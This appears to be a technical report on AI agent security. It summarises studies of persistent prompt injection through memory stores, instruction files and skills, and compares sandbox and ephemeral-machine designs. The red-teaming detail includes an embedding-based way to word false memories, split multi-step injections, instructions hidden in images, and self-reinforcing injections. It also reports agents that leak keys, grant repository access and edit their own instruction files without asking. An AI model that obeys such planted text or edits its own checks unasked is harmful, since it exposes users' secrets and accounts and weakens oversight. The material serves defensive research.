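NVIDIA's other rule forbids the agent from writing to configuration files anywhere, including inside the workspace. This stops the agent from adding hooks or changing the commands that start MCP servers. The rule would also have stopped the Telegram integration, if OpenClaw had no other way to change its settings at the agent's request. It also covers instruction files such as CLAUDE.md.

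NVIDIA wants users to edit these files by hand, and doesn't want the agent to be able to change them even with the user's approval. Claude Code is more permissive. Anthropic tells users in its guide to hooks that they can ask Claude to add or change one. This helps users who find the settings format difficult, but it means the agent must be able to write to files that NVIDIA would block it from changing.

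Neither rule stops a background process like the one in ChatGPT, because its script was in a folder the agent needed to write to. Park recommends disabling background processes or limiting them to specific operations. Nor would the rules stop an altered package inside the project folder, or a hook that was already in the repository when the user downloaded it. An administrator can restrict which hooks run instead of what the agent writes. Anthropic provides a setting that blocks hooks defined by users, projects and most plugins, leaving those the administrator has approved.

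NVIDIA wants the operating system to enforce the restrictions on writing files. A harness can inspect a command before it starts, but it can't monitor what the resulting program does or which other programs it launches. According to a University of Vermont guide, Claude Code can reach the same file through its built-in editing tools or a shell command, and a rule for one route doesn't automatically cover the other.

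Checks inside the harness can also contain mistakes. GitHub Advisory Database's *Claude Code Vulnerable to Command Injection via Piped sed Command* (2026) describes a version of Claude Code that failed to properly check certain combinations of text-editing commands, which let an attacker bypass its restrictions on writing files. An operating system restriction applies to every process in the sandbox, however it started.

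## How an attack stays in memory and instruction files

Unlike a hook or a scheduled task, stored text works only if the model acts on it, so the attacker has to manipulate the model again in each session. But planting text takes much less access than installing a program. A sentence in a notes file can be enough, and many agents write to such files as part of their normal work.

Agents keep this text in several places. A memory store contains short statements that an assistant has saved about its user, such as their preferred airline. Instruction files include CLAUDE.md, AGENTS.md and OpenClaw's SOUL.md, which Zenity Labs' scheduled task kept rewriting. Workspace notes are ordinary documents, such as a record of past decisions, that the agent consults and often updates. A skill is a saved procedure that the agent reuses for one kind of task.

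### Always-loaded and retrieved state

Harnesses load instruction files at the start of every session, so the model receives any text an attacker has added to them, even if that text is unrelated to the task.

Other text enters the context only when the agent or the harness selects it. An instruction file may direct the agent to a folder of notes, but the agent still has to open them. Memory stores vary in what they add to the context. *Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues, 2026) tested three designs. ChatGPT adds every saved memory. Mem0, a memory system for assistants, selects the memories closest in meaning to the user's question. In the third design, a separate model reads the question and picks the memories that seem relevant.

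To compare meanings, a system like Mem0 uses an embedding model, which converts each text into a vector, a list of numbers. Texts with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions, and the system measures this by the cosine of the angle between them. An attacker can exploit the method without seeing the memory store. The attacker guesses *n* questions that the user might later ask, *q*₁ to *q*ₙ, and rewords the false memory *m* to make this average as high as possible:

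(1/*n*) × [cos(*e*(*m*), *e*(*q*₁)) + … + cos(*e*(*m*), *e*(*q*ₙ))]

Here *e* is the conversion into a vector. A language model proposed the rewordings, and Pulipaka and colleagues rejected any that changed the meaning.

When a separate model selected which memories to retrieve, it picked the false memory in 90–98% of tests where the later question was on a related subject, and in 3–18% where it was unrelated. Retrieval therefore does little to protect the tasks the attacker cares about. It mainly keeps the false memory out of unrelated tasks, which gives the user fewer chances to notice it.

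Xie and colleagues measured a lower rate. In their tests, text in places that are always loaded entered the later context every time, while text that the agent had to retrieve entered it about half the time. The agent never searching its memory caused 79.4% of the failures. In Pulipaka and colleagues' tests, retrieval did not depend on the agent deciding to search, which probably explains much of the difference.

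### Three rates that multiply

XSPI-Bench, Xie and colleagues' benchmark, has 486 cases in which an agent handles shopping, travel or finance tasks. The agent system resembles OpenClaw and has a memory, a folder of files and 14 tools. In the first session, the agent receives the attacker's request and may save something. The researchers then end the session, discard the conversation, keep only the stored state and start a second session with an innocent request. The researchers repeated each case three times, with five models.

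An attack has to get through every stage, so its end-to-end success rate is a product:

*S* = *W* × *I* × *A*

*W* is the write rate, the share of attempts in which the agent saves the attacker's text. *I* is the incorporation rate, the share of saved texts that enter the later context. *A* is the activation rate, the share of incorporated texts that produce the result the attacker wanted.

In the shopping cases, the model GLM-5.1 had a write rate of 37.0%, an incorporation rate of 93.3% and an activation rate of 100%. Multiplying them gives 0.370 × 0.933 × 1.000 = 0.345, which matches the measured 34.6% apart from rounding. The much smaller Llama-3.1-8B had a similar total, with 0.963 × 0.744 × 0.396 = 0.284. GLM-5.1 usually didn't save the text but acted on it whenever it came back, whereas Llama saved it nearly every time but usually didn't act on it.

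Across all models and subjects, the write rate averaged 77.4%, the incorporation rate 86.3% and the activation rate 64.6%. The end-to-end success rate, which is the product of these three rates for each model and subject, averaged 41.9%. It differed little by subject, with averages between 40.0% and 45.0%. It varied much more by model, and individual results ranged from 7.5% for Llama on travel to 73.6% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro on finance.

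The success rate also varied with the attacker's aim, from 73.6% for false facts to 35.5% for unwanted actions and only 6.8% for changed preferences. Xie and colleagues explain that a model readily treats a stored fact as background knowledge, while a planted preference has to displace the criteria the agent already uses to choose. When text reached the context but had no effect, the agent had usually kept to those criteria.

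Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Plant, Persist, Trigger*, also found false information more effective than planted instructions. They tested seven models, using another language model to simulate tool results. In memory, false information succeeded in 40.7% of tests and instructions in 32.4%. In skills, the rates were 58.8% and 39.2%. In one case, a user asked the agent to remove a discontinued product from an online shop. The agent used the right tool but took the product number from its stored history, where the attacker had replaced it. A check that compared the agent's action with the user's request would have missed this unless it also checked where the number came from.

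### Getting the text saved

In XSPI-Bench, the attacker can talk to the agent, as a colleague who shares it might. Attacks are harder for an outsider who can only supply a document, and the wording greatly affects the outcome.

Pulipaka and colleagues created 700 pairs, each combining a document, such as a news article, legal filing or piece of code, with a false memory about the user. They used one language model to propose wordings for the attack and another to explain why they had failed, until they had a template they could reuse with any document. When GPT-5.5 controlled its own memory, it saved 99.8% of the false memories about preferences or beliefs and 91.5% of those meant to influence an agent's actions. With an older technique, which hid the false memory in an invented user review, it saved 4.2% and 2.5%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 saved fewer than GPT-5.5 with the new template, at 64.2%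 and 6.5%.

These rates depend partly on the harness. When a separate memory manager decided what to save, GPT-5.5's rates fell to 75.0% and 46.5%. They also fell when the researchers ran GPT-5.5 in a setup modelled on Claude's or Gemini's.

The researchers then tried 25 attacks by hand in the public web versions of three assistants. ChatGPT and Claude each saved the false memory in 24 cases, and Kimi did so in 22. These counts show that the attack carries over from a test setup to products that people use, but they are not success rates, because the researchers had chosen attacks that already worked.

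Coding agents may protect their instruction files better. In *Bad Memory*, Gadgil, Alexander and colleagues (2026) first tried to make Claude Code and Codex overwrite these files by showing them outside content. This did not work reliably, and they suggest that the agents treat the files as more privileged than other text. But they tested this only briefly, without the automated search for wordings that Pulipaka and colleagues used. The older invented-review technique also looked weak until somebody improved it.

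An attacker can also put the instruction in an image. In *MemHarmBench*, Wang, Feng and colleagues (2026) had Claude Code, running Claude Haiku 5.5, rank sellers on a web page. The lowest-scoring seller's image contained a written request to remember this seller and rank it first in future. The agent retained the rule in 52.5% of tests. In a new session, without the page or the earlier conversation, it favoured that seller in 40.0% of tests, compared with 2.5% after a clean image and 42.5% after the same request in ordinary text. A filter that reads only text would miss the request in the image.

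### Splitting an attack over several steps

An attack can also be stored in pieces, as in ClawTrojan, Tan and colleagues' benchmark of harmless-looking steps. In one example, a project note contains a rule that release reports need a short diagnostic block. A later configuration file defines this block as text copied from a file of private notes. When the user asks for a release report, the agent copies the private text into a shared document. Both rules look like ordinary project conventions, and neither alone tells the agent to reveal anything.

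A detector that inspects one step at a time finds only a normal note or tool result. Blocking the final action leaves the planted rules in the workspace, where they can take effect in a later run. Tan and colleagues therefore mark the last point in each attack at which a defence could prevent the harm. By then the rules may have been in the agent's files for several sessions.

ClawTrojan contains 339 attack samples with 919 malicious steps in total. With no added defences, 95.5% of these steps succeeded against GPT-5.4, and in 89.1% of the samples every malicious step succeeded. The step success rates for GLM-5.1 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash were only slightly lower, at 90.1% and 88.0%. Five defences that format prompts, scan text or check single actions left the rate for GPT-5.4 between 88.7% and 94.3%. CaMeL, which tracks where data comes from and limits what the agent can do with it, lowered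 the rate to 74.3%. Only DASGuard, Tan and colleagues' own defence, brought it far below that.

The 95.5% is not an estimate of how often a new attack would work. While building the benchmark, the researchers ran each attack sample on GPT-5.4 and repaired it if it failed, so they fitted the samples to the model they later tested. They also checked the samples on GLM-5.1. DeepSeek-V4-Flash wasn't used in this process, and its 88.0% suggests that the fitting doesn't explain most of the result. Each step also started from a prepared copy of the workspace that already contained the effects of earlier steps, so an early failure couldn't prevent a later success, though it might in a real attack.

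The same fitting complicates the comparison with AgentDojo, where GPT-5.4 had scored zero. AgentDojo's attacks are older and nobody tuned them to this model, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of splitting alone. Li and colleagues came closer to isolating the effect of delay, because they ran the same base cases with and without it. Planted instructions succeeded in 8.8% of tests on average when they had to cause harm during the same request, compared with 32.4% through memory and 39.2% through skills when they could wait for a later one. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the rate rose from 6.2% to 92.6% when the instruction went through a skill. The researchers used a different attack template for each kind of storage, so part of the difference may come from the wording.

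Delay also gives an attacker time to collect missing information. In one simulated case, Qwen3.5-Plus saved a planted instruction in a skill for finding locations. When the user later asked for nearby coffee shops, the agent first asked for the identifier of a private code repository and the name of a collaborator. The user supplied both without knowing what they were for. The agent then gave the collaborator access to the repository and listed the coffee shops. Attacks of this kind succeeded in 39.0% of tests through skills, compared with 0.5% within a single request.

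### When the text is already in the file

An attacker who can write to the user's files can plant instructions there without getting the agent to save them. NVIDIA's security testers described a case in which a malicious dependency (a software package that a project relies on) wrote an AGENTS.md file for Codex to follow. OpenAI replied that the attack adds little to the risk a compromised dependency already poses.

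A malicious package can already run its own code, but planting text in an instruction file also lets the attacker influence the code and advice that the user requests from the agent and expects to trust. The planted text can stay in the project after the user removes the package. How much this adds to the attack depends on whether the model follows the text.

Gadgil and colleagues tested this by planting text themselves in the workspace of a fictional software engineer, then giving Claude Code or Codex an ordinary task. A rule in the instruction file required new Python files to include code that reads the user's private login key and prints it. A rule in the project notes required an old package version with known security flaws. A rule in a file on general behaviour required the agent to recommend a particular credit card in any financial advice. The table shows how often the agent complied,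 as a percentage of ten trials.

| Model | Harness | Exposed the key | Installed the flawed package | Recommended the card |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Claude Code | 80 | 100 | 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Code | 0 | 90 | 0 |
| GPT-5.2 | Codex | 30 | 0 | 40 |
| GPT-5.5 | Codex | 0 | 80 | 100 |

The newer and stronger models rejected the plainly harmful rule but usually installed the flawed package, because a request for a specific version is normal in software work. GPT-5.2 scored zero for the package only because it left the installation to the user after accepting the rule to install it. In one case, it also copied the attacker's rule from the project notes, which it might not open, into AGENTS.md, which Codex always loads.

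Ten trials give only a rough estimate of the true rate. A result of 0% is compatible with a true rate of about 30%, and Haiku exposed the key in 80% of trials in one run of the experiment and 60% in another.

The credit card results also show that Xie and colleagues' 6.8% for changed preferences does not hold in every case. GPT-5.5 recommended the card every time. The user had asked an open question about managing everyday spending, so the recommendation could fit into an otherwise reasonable answer. Another file in the workspace had an instruction to stay neutral between brands, and both Claude models cited it when they rejected the planted rule. A planted preference may be more likely to succeed when the agent has few firm criteria for a choice or gives them little weight.

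### Refusing an instruction without removing it

Gadgil and colleagues also ran sequences of three sessions, with an unrelated task in the middle session. Claude Opus 4.7 never exposed the key in either test session, but the rule was still in the file at the end of all ten sequences. When it found the credit card rule, it told the user that the text looked like an injection and offered to delete it, but usually left the file unchanged. Across the sequences that combined two different attacks, Opus had the lowest attack success rate of the four models (18.3%), but it also left the planted text in place most often (93.3%). If the user later switches to a weaker model, perhaps after reaching a usage limit, that model will read the same rule.

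The Codex models more often removed the rule about the key, and sometimes wrote a safety rule in its place. This protects later sessions, but it requires the agent to edit its own instruction files without asking, which an attacker also wants. Blocking all such edits, as NVIDIA recommends, would prevent both the helpful edits and the malicious ones.

The planted rule can also spread harmful code to other files. With Haiku, the rate of key exposure rose from 60% in the first test session to 100% in the second. The first session had put the harmful code into a project file, and the researchers think the agent was less suspicious in the second because it found the code already in use. Deleting the rule from CLAUDE.md then would not have removed the code from the project file.

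An agent may follow a planted rule without any visible sign in its work. Wang and colleagues give the example of an imported note with an instruction to name a certain company as the recipient in future expense summaries. The agent saves the rule, and someone removes the note. In a later session, the agent writes a complete summary with the wrong recipient, although the expense record has the right one. Wang and colleagues also tested OpenClaw and Claude Code. In 55.7% of the cases where the agent had retained a rule from outside content, it adopted the attacker's choice, finished the user's task and showed no odd behaviour such as loops or contradictions.

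### How the effect changes over time

Planted text that fails once may work later. Li and colleagues took the cases in which Qwen3.5-Plus had saved a planted instruction in its memory but had not carried it out, and tried again in a fresh session, with nothing added by the attacker. The share of saved instructions that had succeeded rose from 41.0% after the first try to 85.6% after the second. For instructions saved in skills, it rose only from 27.2% to 28.6%.

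Ordinary use weakens planted text only slowly. Wang and colleagues ran four unrelated Claude Code sessions between the attack and the test. Where the agent had initially retained the planted rule, the success rate fell from 70.0% to 60.0% with GPT-5 and from 62.5% to 50.0% with Gemini 2.5 Flash. In a test by Li and colleagues over 20 requests, the rate for false information in skills fell from 68.5% to 63.1%. The rate for false information that was only in the conversation history fell further, from 62.7% to 40.7%, and that information would have disappeared at the end of the session.

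Some memory systems keep only the most recent entries, so old text eventually drops out. An attacker can counter this with text that leads the agent to save it again before it expires. *Zombie Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) studies such self-reinforcing injections. According to Gadgil and colleagues, it covers both memory with a moving window of recent entries and memory that the agent searches. Text in a searchable memory can stay indefinitely, but it has to resemble a later question closely enough for the system to retrieve it.

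### What detectors catch

Xie and colleagues tested four openly available detectors on XSPI-Bench. They scanned the first session, in which the attacker plants the text, and the second, in which the text comes back. The second-session results include only attacks that were saved and re-entered the context. The table gives the percentage of attacks detected.

| Detector | When the attacker plants the text | When the text returns |
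|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 14.8 | 36.2 |
| Prompt-Guard-86M | 3.7 | 15.3 |
| Llama-Guard-3-8B | 3.7 | 0.4 |
| Llama-Prompt-Guard-2-86M | 0.0 | 0.4 |

These models are small, and a larger detector might do better. But some of the attacks are hard for any detector to catch, because a false claim doesn't have to contain a command or suspicious wording, and the request to save it looks like many legitimate requests. The detector would need information showing that the claim is false or that the person who supplied it had no authority to do so.

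Warnings to the model are more effective, but not consistently. Pulipaka and colleagues added a simple instruction not to follow requests in outside content to save memories, and GPT-5.5 still saved 94.6% of the false memories about preferences or beliefs. Improving the instruction by automated search reduced this to 1.2%. When the attacker was then allowed to search for new wordings against the improved instruction, the rate rose to 15.2% for GPT-5.5 and from 6.2% to 64.6% for Kimi K2.6, but stayed at zero for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

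Checking what an agent is about to save can stop malicious text before it becomes persistent. Li and colleagues used a monitor that inspected tool results and could block unsafe changes to memory and skills. It reduced the attack success rate, averaged over four models, from 31.8% to 16.4%, the lowest average of the three defences they tried.

### Why the success rates differ

The studies report anything from 0% to 100%, largely because they start and stop counting at different points. The table compares their main results.

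| Study | How the text reaches storage | Where the agent runs | What the rate counts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xie and colleagues | The attacker asks the agent to save it | A test system resembling OpenClaw | All attempts | 41.9% on average |
| Tan and colleagues | Notes, files and tool results, in several steps | A test system resembling OpenClaw | Single malicious steps | 95.5% for GPT-5.4 |
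| Gadgil and colleagues | The researchers plant it | Claude Code and Codex | Trials with the text in place | 0–100%, by model and goal |
| Pulipaka and colleagues | A document the user shares | Rebuilt assistant setups, with OpenClaw for actions | All three stages, for related questions | 41.0–73.9% for conversation, 3.0–66.0% for actions |
| Li and colleagues | A poisoned tool result | Simulated tools | All tests | Averages of 31.5–58.8% through memory or skills |
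| Wang and colleagues | Outside content, with a task that asks the agent to adopt a convention | OpenClaw and Claude Code | Only cases where the agent retained the rule | 59.4–76.4% |

The choice of denominator has the largest effect on the reported rates. Wang and colleagues' main rates exclude every case in which the agent failed to retain the rule. If an agent retained half of the rules and followed 70% of those, the table would show 70%, although only 35% of the attacks had succeeded. Their exposure task also asked the agent to adopt a workflow convention, and they allowed one follow-up if it hadn't done so. An agent that merely reads a poisoned page gets no such encouragement. Gadgil and colleagues also skip the retention stage, because they plant the text themselves.

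How safe a model looks therefore depends on the stage at which it resists an attack. In tests by Pulipaka and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.6 saved only 6.5% of false memories about agent actions. Once such a memory was saved and the later task was related to it, retrieval succeeded 94% of the time and the model acted on the memory in 60% of tests. Combining the three stages gives an overall attack success rate of less than 4%. A study that began with the memory already saved would have reported 60% for the same model.

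The studies also tested different models. Wang and colleagues' main results come from GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, both from 2025, while Xie and colleagues' average includes Llama-3.1-8B, which is older and very small. None of the studies tested Claude Opus 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, which do well against ordinary injections. Newer or larger models are not always safer against these attacks. Of the four sizes of Qwen3 that Li and colleagues compared, the largest was compromised most often.

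Attack success rates measured in simulation seem to be similar to those in a real agent. Li and colleagues repeated their attack in OpenCode, a real coding agent, with working files, databases and web requests. The attack succeeded in 40.0% of 150 tasks with Qwen3.5-Plus, close to the 36.9% they had measured for that model on a balanced set of simulated cases. The tasks differed, so this is only a rough check.

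The tests by Pulipaka and colleagues and the image test by Wang and colleagues come closest to showing what one poisoned web page or document could do, because both begin with outside content and count the attempts that fail along the way. Success rates ranged from 3% to 74% when the later task was related to the planted text, with the 40.0% for Claude Haiku 5.5 in the middle. When the later task was unrelated, Pulipaka and colleagues measured success rates of at most 5%.

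## How ephemeral and immutable machines work

Detectors and careful models protect an agent only from attacks they recognise. Replacing the agent's machine also removes attacks that nobody has noticed.

### Origins in server management

The idea began as a way to keep servers in order, not as a defence against attackers. In *Phoenix Server* (2012), Martin Fowler recommended destroying and rebuilding servers at regular intervals, mainly to avoid configuration drift, the build-up of small changes that staff make to a running server and never record. Tools such as Puppet and Chef can reapply recorded settings, but only those they manage. A rebuild removes every unrecorded change.

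A year later, Chad Fowler (2013), in *Trash Your Servers and Burn Your Code*, proposed the stricter rule of replacing systems instead of changing them, even for an upgrade. His team had begun doing this to avoid the problems he described in old servers, such as quick edits made during outages and scheduled jobs that only one person understood. O'Reilly's *An introduction to immutable infrastructure* credits his post with the term "immutable infrastructure", but says it still has no rigorous or standard definition.

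An attacker's change is also unrecorded. On SocialNet, Puppet would have removed the malicious software source only if its settings covered the list of sources, whereas a rebuild from the original image would have removed it regardless. But drift builds up over months and an attacker may need only minutes, so a rebuild schedule that controls drift can be far too slow for security.

### One machine's life

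Suppose SocialNet's operator moves the agent from its months-old virtual machine to disposable ones.

The operator first writes a recipe that lists the operating system, the tools the agent needs and the exact version of each. A colleague reviews the recipe, then a build program follows it and stores the result as an image. As long as no agent takes part in the build, nothing an agent has read can affect the image. Fixing the versions also stops a malicious new release of a tool from entering the image unnoticed, although the reviewer could still miss a version that was already malicious when the operator chose it.

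The build program then computes the image's hash, a short fingerprint that changes if even one byte of the image does. The operator uses this hash to tell the platform which image to start machines from. A name such as "latest" would be less safe, because somebody could later attach it to a different image. *Why bother with immutable infrastructure?*, a blog post by an engineer who worked on Netflix's databases, points out that a hash also lets an operator confirm that many machines have identical images. A matching hash doesn't mean the image is safe, since a poisoned image has a valid hash too.

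When a task arrives, the platform starts an instance, a running machine made from the image. The system disk is read-only, with a temporary writable layer on top. If the agent edits a system file, the operating system copies the file into this layer and changes the copy, which programs then open instead of the original. The agent can therefore install software and change settings as on any computer. If injected text leads it to add a malicious software source, the source works for the rest of the task, but it exists only in this instance's layer and does not affect the image or other instances.

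The platform then supplies the task, any files it needs and credentials with as few permissions as possible. A repository containing a malicious hook can enter at this point, even if the image is clean. Destroying the machine later doesn't disable a stolen key, so it is best to keep valuable keys off the machine altogether. OpenAI's *Cloud environments* describes how Codex's cloud version makes secrets available to the setup script and removes them before the agent starts. Anthropic's *Cloud environments* describes a proxy that adds keys to the agent's requests after the requests leave the machine.

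When the agent finishes, the platform copies out a limited set of results. In the sandboxes it rents to developers, OpenAI publishes the files in one output folder as copies that nobody can change and that remain available after the sandbox is gone. A cloud session of Claude Code pushes a branch, a separate line of changes to the project's code, for the user to review (Anthropic's *Get started with Claude Code in the cloud*). For SocialNet's agent, the result could be a proposed edit to the recipe the operator uses to build the site's servers. The attacker's software source would appear as one line in that proposal, with a plausible explanation beside it. A reviewer might still accept the line, but would at least see it before it reached a server.

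Finally, the platform deletes the instance, including its memory and writable layer, which removes anything an attacker left on the machine. Pausing the machine wouldn't do this, because a paused machine keeps its disk. According to NVIDIA, limiting a sandbox's lifetime also keeps code and secrets from accumulating in it. An attacker who gets into a new machine finds only what the current task needed.

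### Fixed but long-lived, short-lived but altered

A read-only disk doesn't keep an attacker out of a long-lived machine. A web server might start from a reviewed image and run until the next release three months later. An attacker who exploits a bug in it could run a program entirely in its working memory for up to three months. The server would still meet the definition in *Immutable Server*, because its operators haven't modified it.

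A poisoned snapshot can come from ordinary setup work. Suppose a developer prepares a machine with an agent's help and saves a snapshot so that colleagues can skip the work. If the agent read a poisoned README during setup and added a hook to its own settings, every short-lived machine that colleagues start from the snapshot will have the hook.

The developer could have avoided this by taking the snapshot before the agent read anything. Codex does this, saving a reusable container after the setup script runs and before the agent phase begins. If the setup script installed a malicious package, the saved copy would still contain it.

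### What separates the machine from its host

Deleting a disposable machine doesn't remove an attacker's code that has already escaped to the computer hosting it. How hard it is to escape depends largely on the kernel, the core of an operating system, which controls access to memory, files and devices. Programs send it requests for that access, and a bug in how it handles a request can give a program control of the whole computer.

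| Boundary | Kernel that handles the agent's programs | What an attacker has to defeat to reach the host |
|---|---|---|
| Operating system sandbox | The host's, with rules on files and network access | The rules or the host's kernel |
| Container, such as Docker | The host's, which shows the container its own files and processes | The host's kernel |
| gVisor | A substitute that runs as an ordinary program on the host | The substitute, then the host's kernel |
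| MicroVM, such as Firecracker, or full virtual machine | Its own | The hypervisor, the software that runs virtual machines |

A microVM is a virtual machine with few simulated devices, so it starts faster than a conventional virtual machine and gives an attacker less to exploit. NVIDIA recommends microVMs or similar virtualisation so that agents don't share a kernel with the host.

In practice, other components may be weaker than the boundary itself. Anthropic reports that its hypervisors and gVisor have been dependable across its products, while a network proxy it wrote itself failed. Its virtual machines also prevented corporate customers' security software from monitoring activity inside them. Anthropic lets administrators collect event logs afterwards, but concedes that this isn't the same as live monitoring.

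A machine with a stronger boundary can still start quickly. According to *Fault-Tolerant Sandboxing for AI Coding Agents* (Yan, 2025), a full virtual machine often takes tens of seconds to start. The developer Simon Willison (2026) found that the cloud company Fly.io could take up to about a minute to supply one of its Fly Machines, which are microVMs. Fly.io's newer product, Sprites, runs on the same kind of machine, but the company's demonstration created one in 1.0 seconds. Sprites start faster because Fly.io keeps a pool of unused machines ready, which Willison explains is possible because all Sprites start from the same standard container. Using one fixed image for everybody therefore helps with speed as well as security.

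Fly.io's figures describe one vendor's whole service, so they don't show how much of the time the boundary takes. For many projects that time hardly matters, because installing the project's software takes much longer. In *How to properly utilize Codex VM cache*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a developer complained of waiting 15 minutes for changes of a few lines. Installing the programming language and its tools, then analysing the project, took 13 minutes or more each time. A machine that starts in one second would have saved almost none of that time, though this is one person's experience with a demanding project.

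### Per command, task, session or project

| Lifetime | What an attacker's change to the machine can affect | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| One command | The rest of that command | A delay at every step, and the loss of running programs |
| One task | The rest of the task | Preparing the project again for each task |
| One session | Every later request in the session | Preparing the project again for each session |
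| One project | All later work on the project | Little delay, but unrecorded changes build up |

Replacing the machine after each command gives an attacker the least time, but most agents depend on the effects of earlier commands. Yan's prototype therefore undoes only failures. It copies the project folder before a risky command and restores the copy if the command reports an error. With a 250 MB folder, this increased the time to install a package from 4.69 to 6.51 seconds, or by 39% (Yan gives 14.5%, which doesn't match these times). The prototype rolled back all 20 failures in its test. But it would keep the result of a malicious installation that finished normally, as the one on SocialNet did, so it protects against accidents more than attacks.

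Agent services commonly create a new machine for each session. Anthropic's service for developers creates a fresh Linux container for every session, even when several sessions share one saved configuration (Anthropic's *Cloud environment setup*). Mistral also creates a new sandbox for each session of its coding agent, and deletes it when the session ends (Mistral's *Sandbox environment*).

How much this protects the user depends on when a session ends. In a Claude Code cloud session, the virtual machine saves its files and pauses after a few minutes without activity. The user's next message restores the same machine, or starts a new one if the platform has reclaimed it. OpenAI keeps its rented sandboxes alive between requests by sending them regular signals, and may delete one only after an hour without signals or activity. A user who keeps returning to one session for weeks may therefore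 have the same machine for the whole project.

### What current products do

For each of six products, the table shows what a new session or task starts from and what the agent can change that outlasts the machine. GitHub now calls its coding agent Copilot cloud agent.

| Product | Where commands run | Starting point | What can outlast the machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| claude.ai | gVisor container on Anthropic's servers | An empty per-session file system | Changes in services the user has connected |
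| Claude Code, local | The user's computer, with an optional sandbox | The computer as the last session left it | Everything the agent writes |
| Claude Code, cloud | Virtual machine | A fresh machine and a copy of the repository | The branch it pushes |
| Claude Cowork | Virtual machine on the user's computer | The user's chosen folder and `.claude` folder | Changes to those folders |
| Codex, cloud | Container on OpenAI's servers | A new or recently saved container and the repository | Code changes that the user accepts |
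| Copilot cloud agent | Temporary GitHub Actions machine | A new machine, the setup steps and the repository | Changes to the repository |

Claude Code and Claude Cowork differ partly because they have different users. Claude Code's users are mostly developers, and at first it asked them to approve each write, shell command and network connection. They approved about 93% of the requests, and Anthropic concluded that many had stopped paying attention. Anthropic then added the sandbox, which allows writing only in the workspace and blocks network access by default. This cut approval requests by 84%. But the sandbox doesn't affect how long a change lasts, so a poisoned file in the workspace is still there the next day.

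Cowork is for office workers, and Anthropic didn't expect them to judge shell commands, so it runs Cowork in a virtual machine, a boundary that doesn't depend on their approval. The virtual machine has its own kernel and can access only the folders shared with it, which users can make read-only or protect from deletion. Cowork's `.claude` folder can hold settings and instruction files, and replacing the virtual machine would not clean that folder because it is on the user's own disk. Cowork therefore has one of the strongest boundaries in the table, but its starting state carries over from one session to the next.

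Codex and Copilot prepare the machine before the agent starts work. Codex runs a setup script with internet access, then turns it off by default for the agent. GitHub's *About customizing Copilot cloud agent's development environment* describes a similar file of setup steps. If a step fails, Copilot skips the rest and starts work on the machine as it is. In OpenAI's rented sandboxes, a failed setup command prevents the agent from starting. GitHub's approach lets work continue after a failure, but two agents with the same setup file can start on machines that are set up differently. Customers can also run Copilot on their own machines, and GitHub recommends using each machine for only one job. An ordinary server reused for several jobs would keep whatever earlier agents left on it.

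### Keeping the agent loop outside

The harness can run outside the disposable machine. *Building Agents that Don't Break Themselves*, a post on Fly.io's blog, describes the loop as the agent's brains and the machine that runs its commands as its hands. The loop only calls a model and chooses tools, so it can stay on a stable server while the commands run on the disposable machine.

OpenAI's *Self-hosted sandboxes* describes one version of this design. OpenAI runs the harness, and the customer runs a small program called an executor on their own machine. The executor connects to OpenAI. When the model requests a shell command, the harness sends it to the executor, which runs it and returns the output for the next step. The customer's main API key stays off the machine. The executor uses a separate key, which code written by the agent can read, but that key only allows someone to connect a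 machine to a session.

A command that takes over the disposable machine therefore doesn't take over the harness. It can't rewrite the conversation history or the program that decides what to run next, unless it also escapes the machine or the harness loads its settings from a folder the agent can edit.

Anthropic moved Cowork's loop out of the virtual machine for reliability rather than security. While the loop was inside, any fault in starting the virtual machine made Cowork unusable, and Claude couldn't help fix it. Anthropic considers the effect on security minimal because the virtual machine still confines the code the agent runs. One advantage of the earlier design was that no program outside the virtual machine could exempt a command from the machine's limits. Claude Code has such a program, and Anthropic warns that a persuasive injection or a careless approval can get it to run a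 command outside the sandbox.

Command output still enters the model's context, so text in a poisoned log reaches the model no matter which machine the agent used to read it. Fly.io's post recommends a long-lived loop because an agent improves as its memory, skills and history grow. Attackers plant text in these stores, and destroying the machine that runs the commands does not remove it.

Other programs may also run beside the loop. Anthropic moved Cowork's local MCP servers onto the user's computer because they were hard to audit inside the virtual machine, they broke when the virtual machine updated, and they sometimes needed a database on the host. In OpenAI's design, the executor can run local MCP servers inside the disposable machine.

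Fly.io's internal troubleshooting agent, SpriteDoc, gives each session its own Sprite but runs every session's loop in one process on one server, so an attacker who exploited a flaw in that process might reach all of its users. Fly.io's post also describes a setup in which Hermes, an open-source personal agent, no longer asks for approval before dangerous commands because they run in a Sprite. That is reasonable for commands that can damage only the Sprite, but riskier for commands that use an account outside it.

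### The case for durable machines

In January 2026, Kurt Mackey of Fly.io argued in *Code And Let Live* that ephemeral sandboxes are obsolete and that agents need computers that keep their state. He discloses that he is selling such a computer, called a Sprite. It has 100 GB of storage and sleeps when idle. The user can save a checkpoint and return to it later, which took about one second in Mackey's demonstration.

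His simplest complaint is that an agent on a disposable machine has to rebuild the development environment for every set of changes, which a human developer would never do. The usual solution is to prepare the environment in advance. Codex's standard image already includes common programming languages, and GitHub's setup steps can install a project's own dependencies. Claude Code's cloud version runs a setup script and starts later sessions from the result, according to Classmethod's *What I learned from using Claude Code on the web for a bit*. Preparation doesn't always work well, though, and the developer who complained about Codex on the forum was still waiting after OpenAI had introduced caching.

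Mackey also objects that developers have to set up databases and storage services outside the sandbox because they can't leave a file in it and expect to find it later. Agents on disposable machines often write their progress into "plan files" for the same reason. Explicit exports reduce the inconvenience but don't remove it, because somebody has to decide in advance what to keep. Exports do have some security value, though, because a reviewer can read a plan file or a list of code changes but can't realistically inspect 100 GB of disk for a single altered program. Developers lose most of this advantage if they move all of the agent's working state to an outside database.

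Long tasks are harder to handle because sandbox providers often set time limits. Mackey estimates that 99% of agent runs in sandboxes need less than 15 minutes, but he had an agent build a documentation site by testing examples against a live service one at a time, which took much longer. *TenonAgent* (Zhang, Xuan and colleagues, 2026) shows that a long task doesn't always need one continuous machine. In this system, a controller outside the sandbox keeps the agent's history, and a separate workspace keeps its files. After each action, the system checks whether it could rebuild the sandbox from these. If so, it may destroy the sandbox while the agent waits for the model, then create another for the next action. If the agent still needs something that exists only in a running program, such as an open shell, the system keeps the sandbox.

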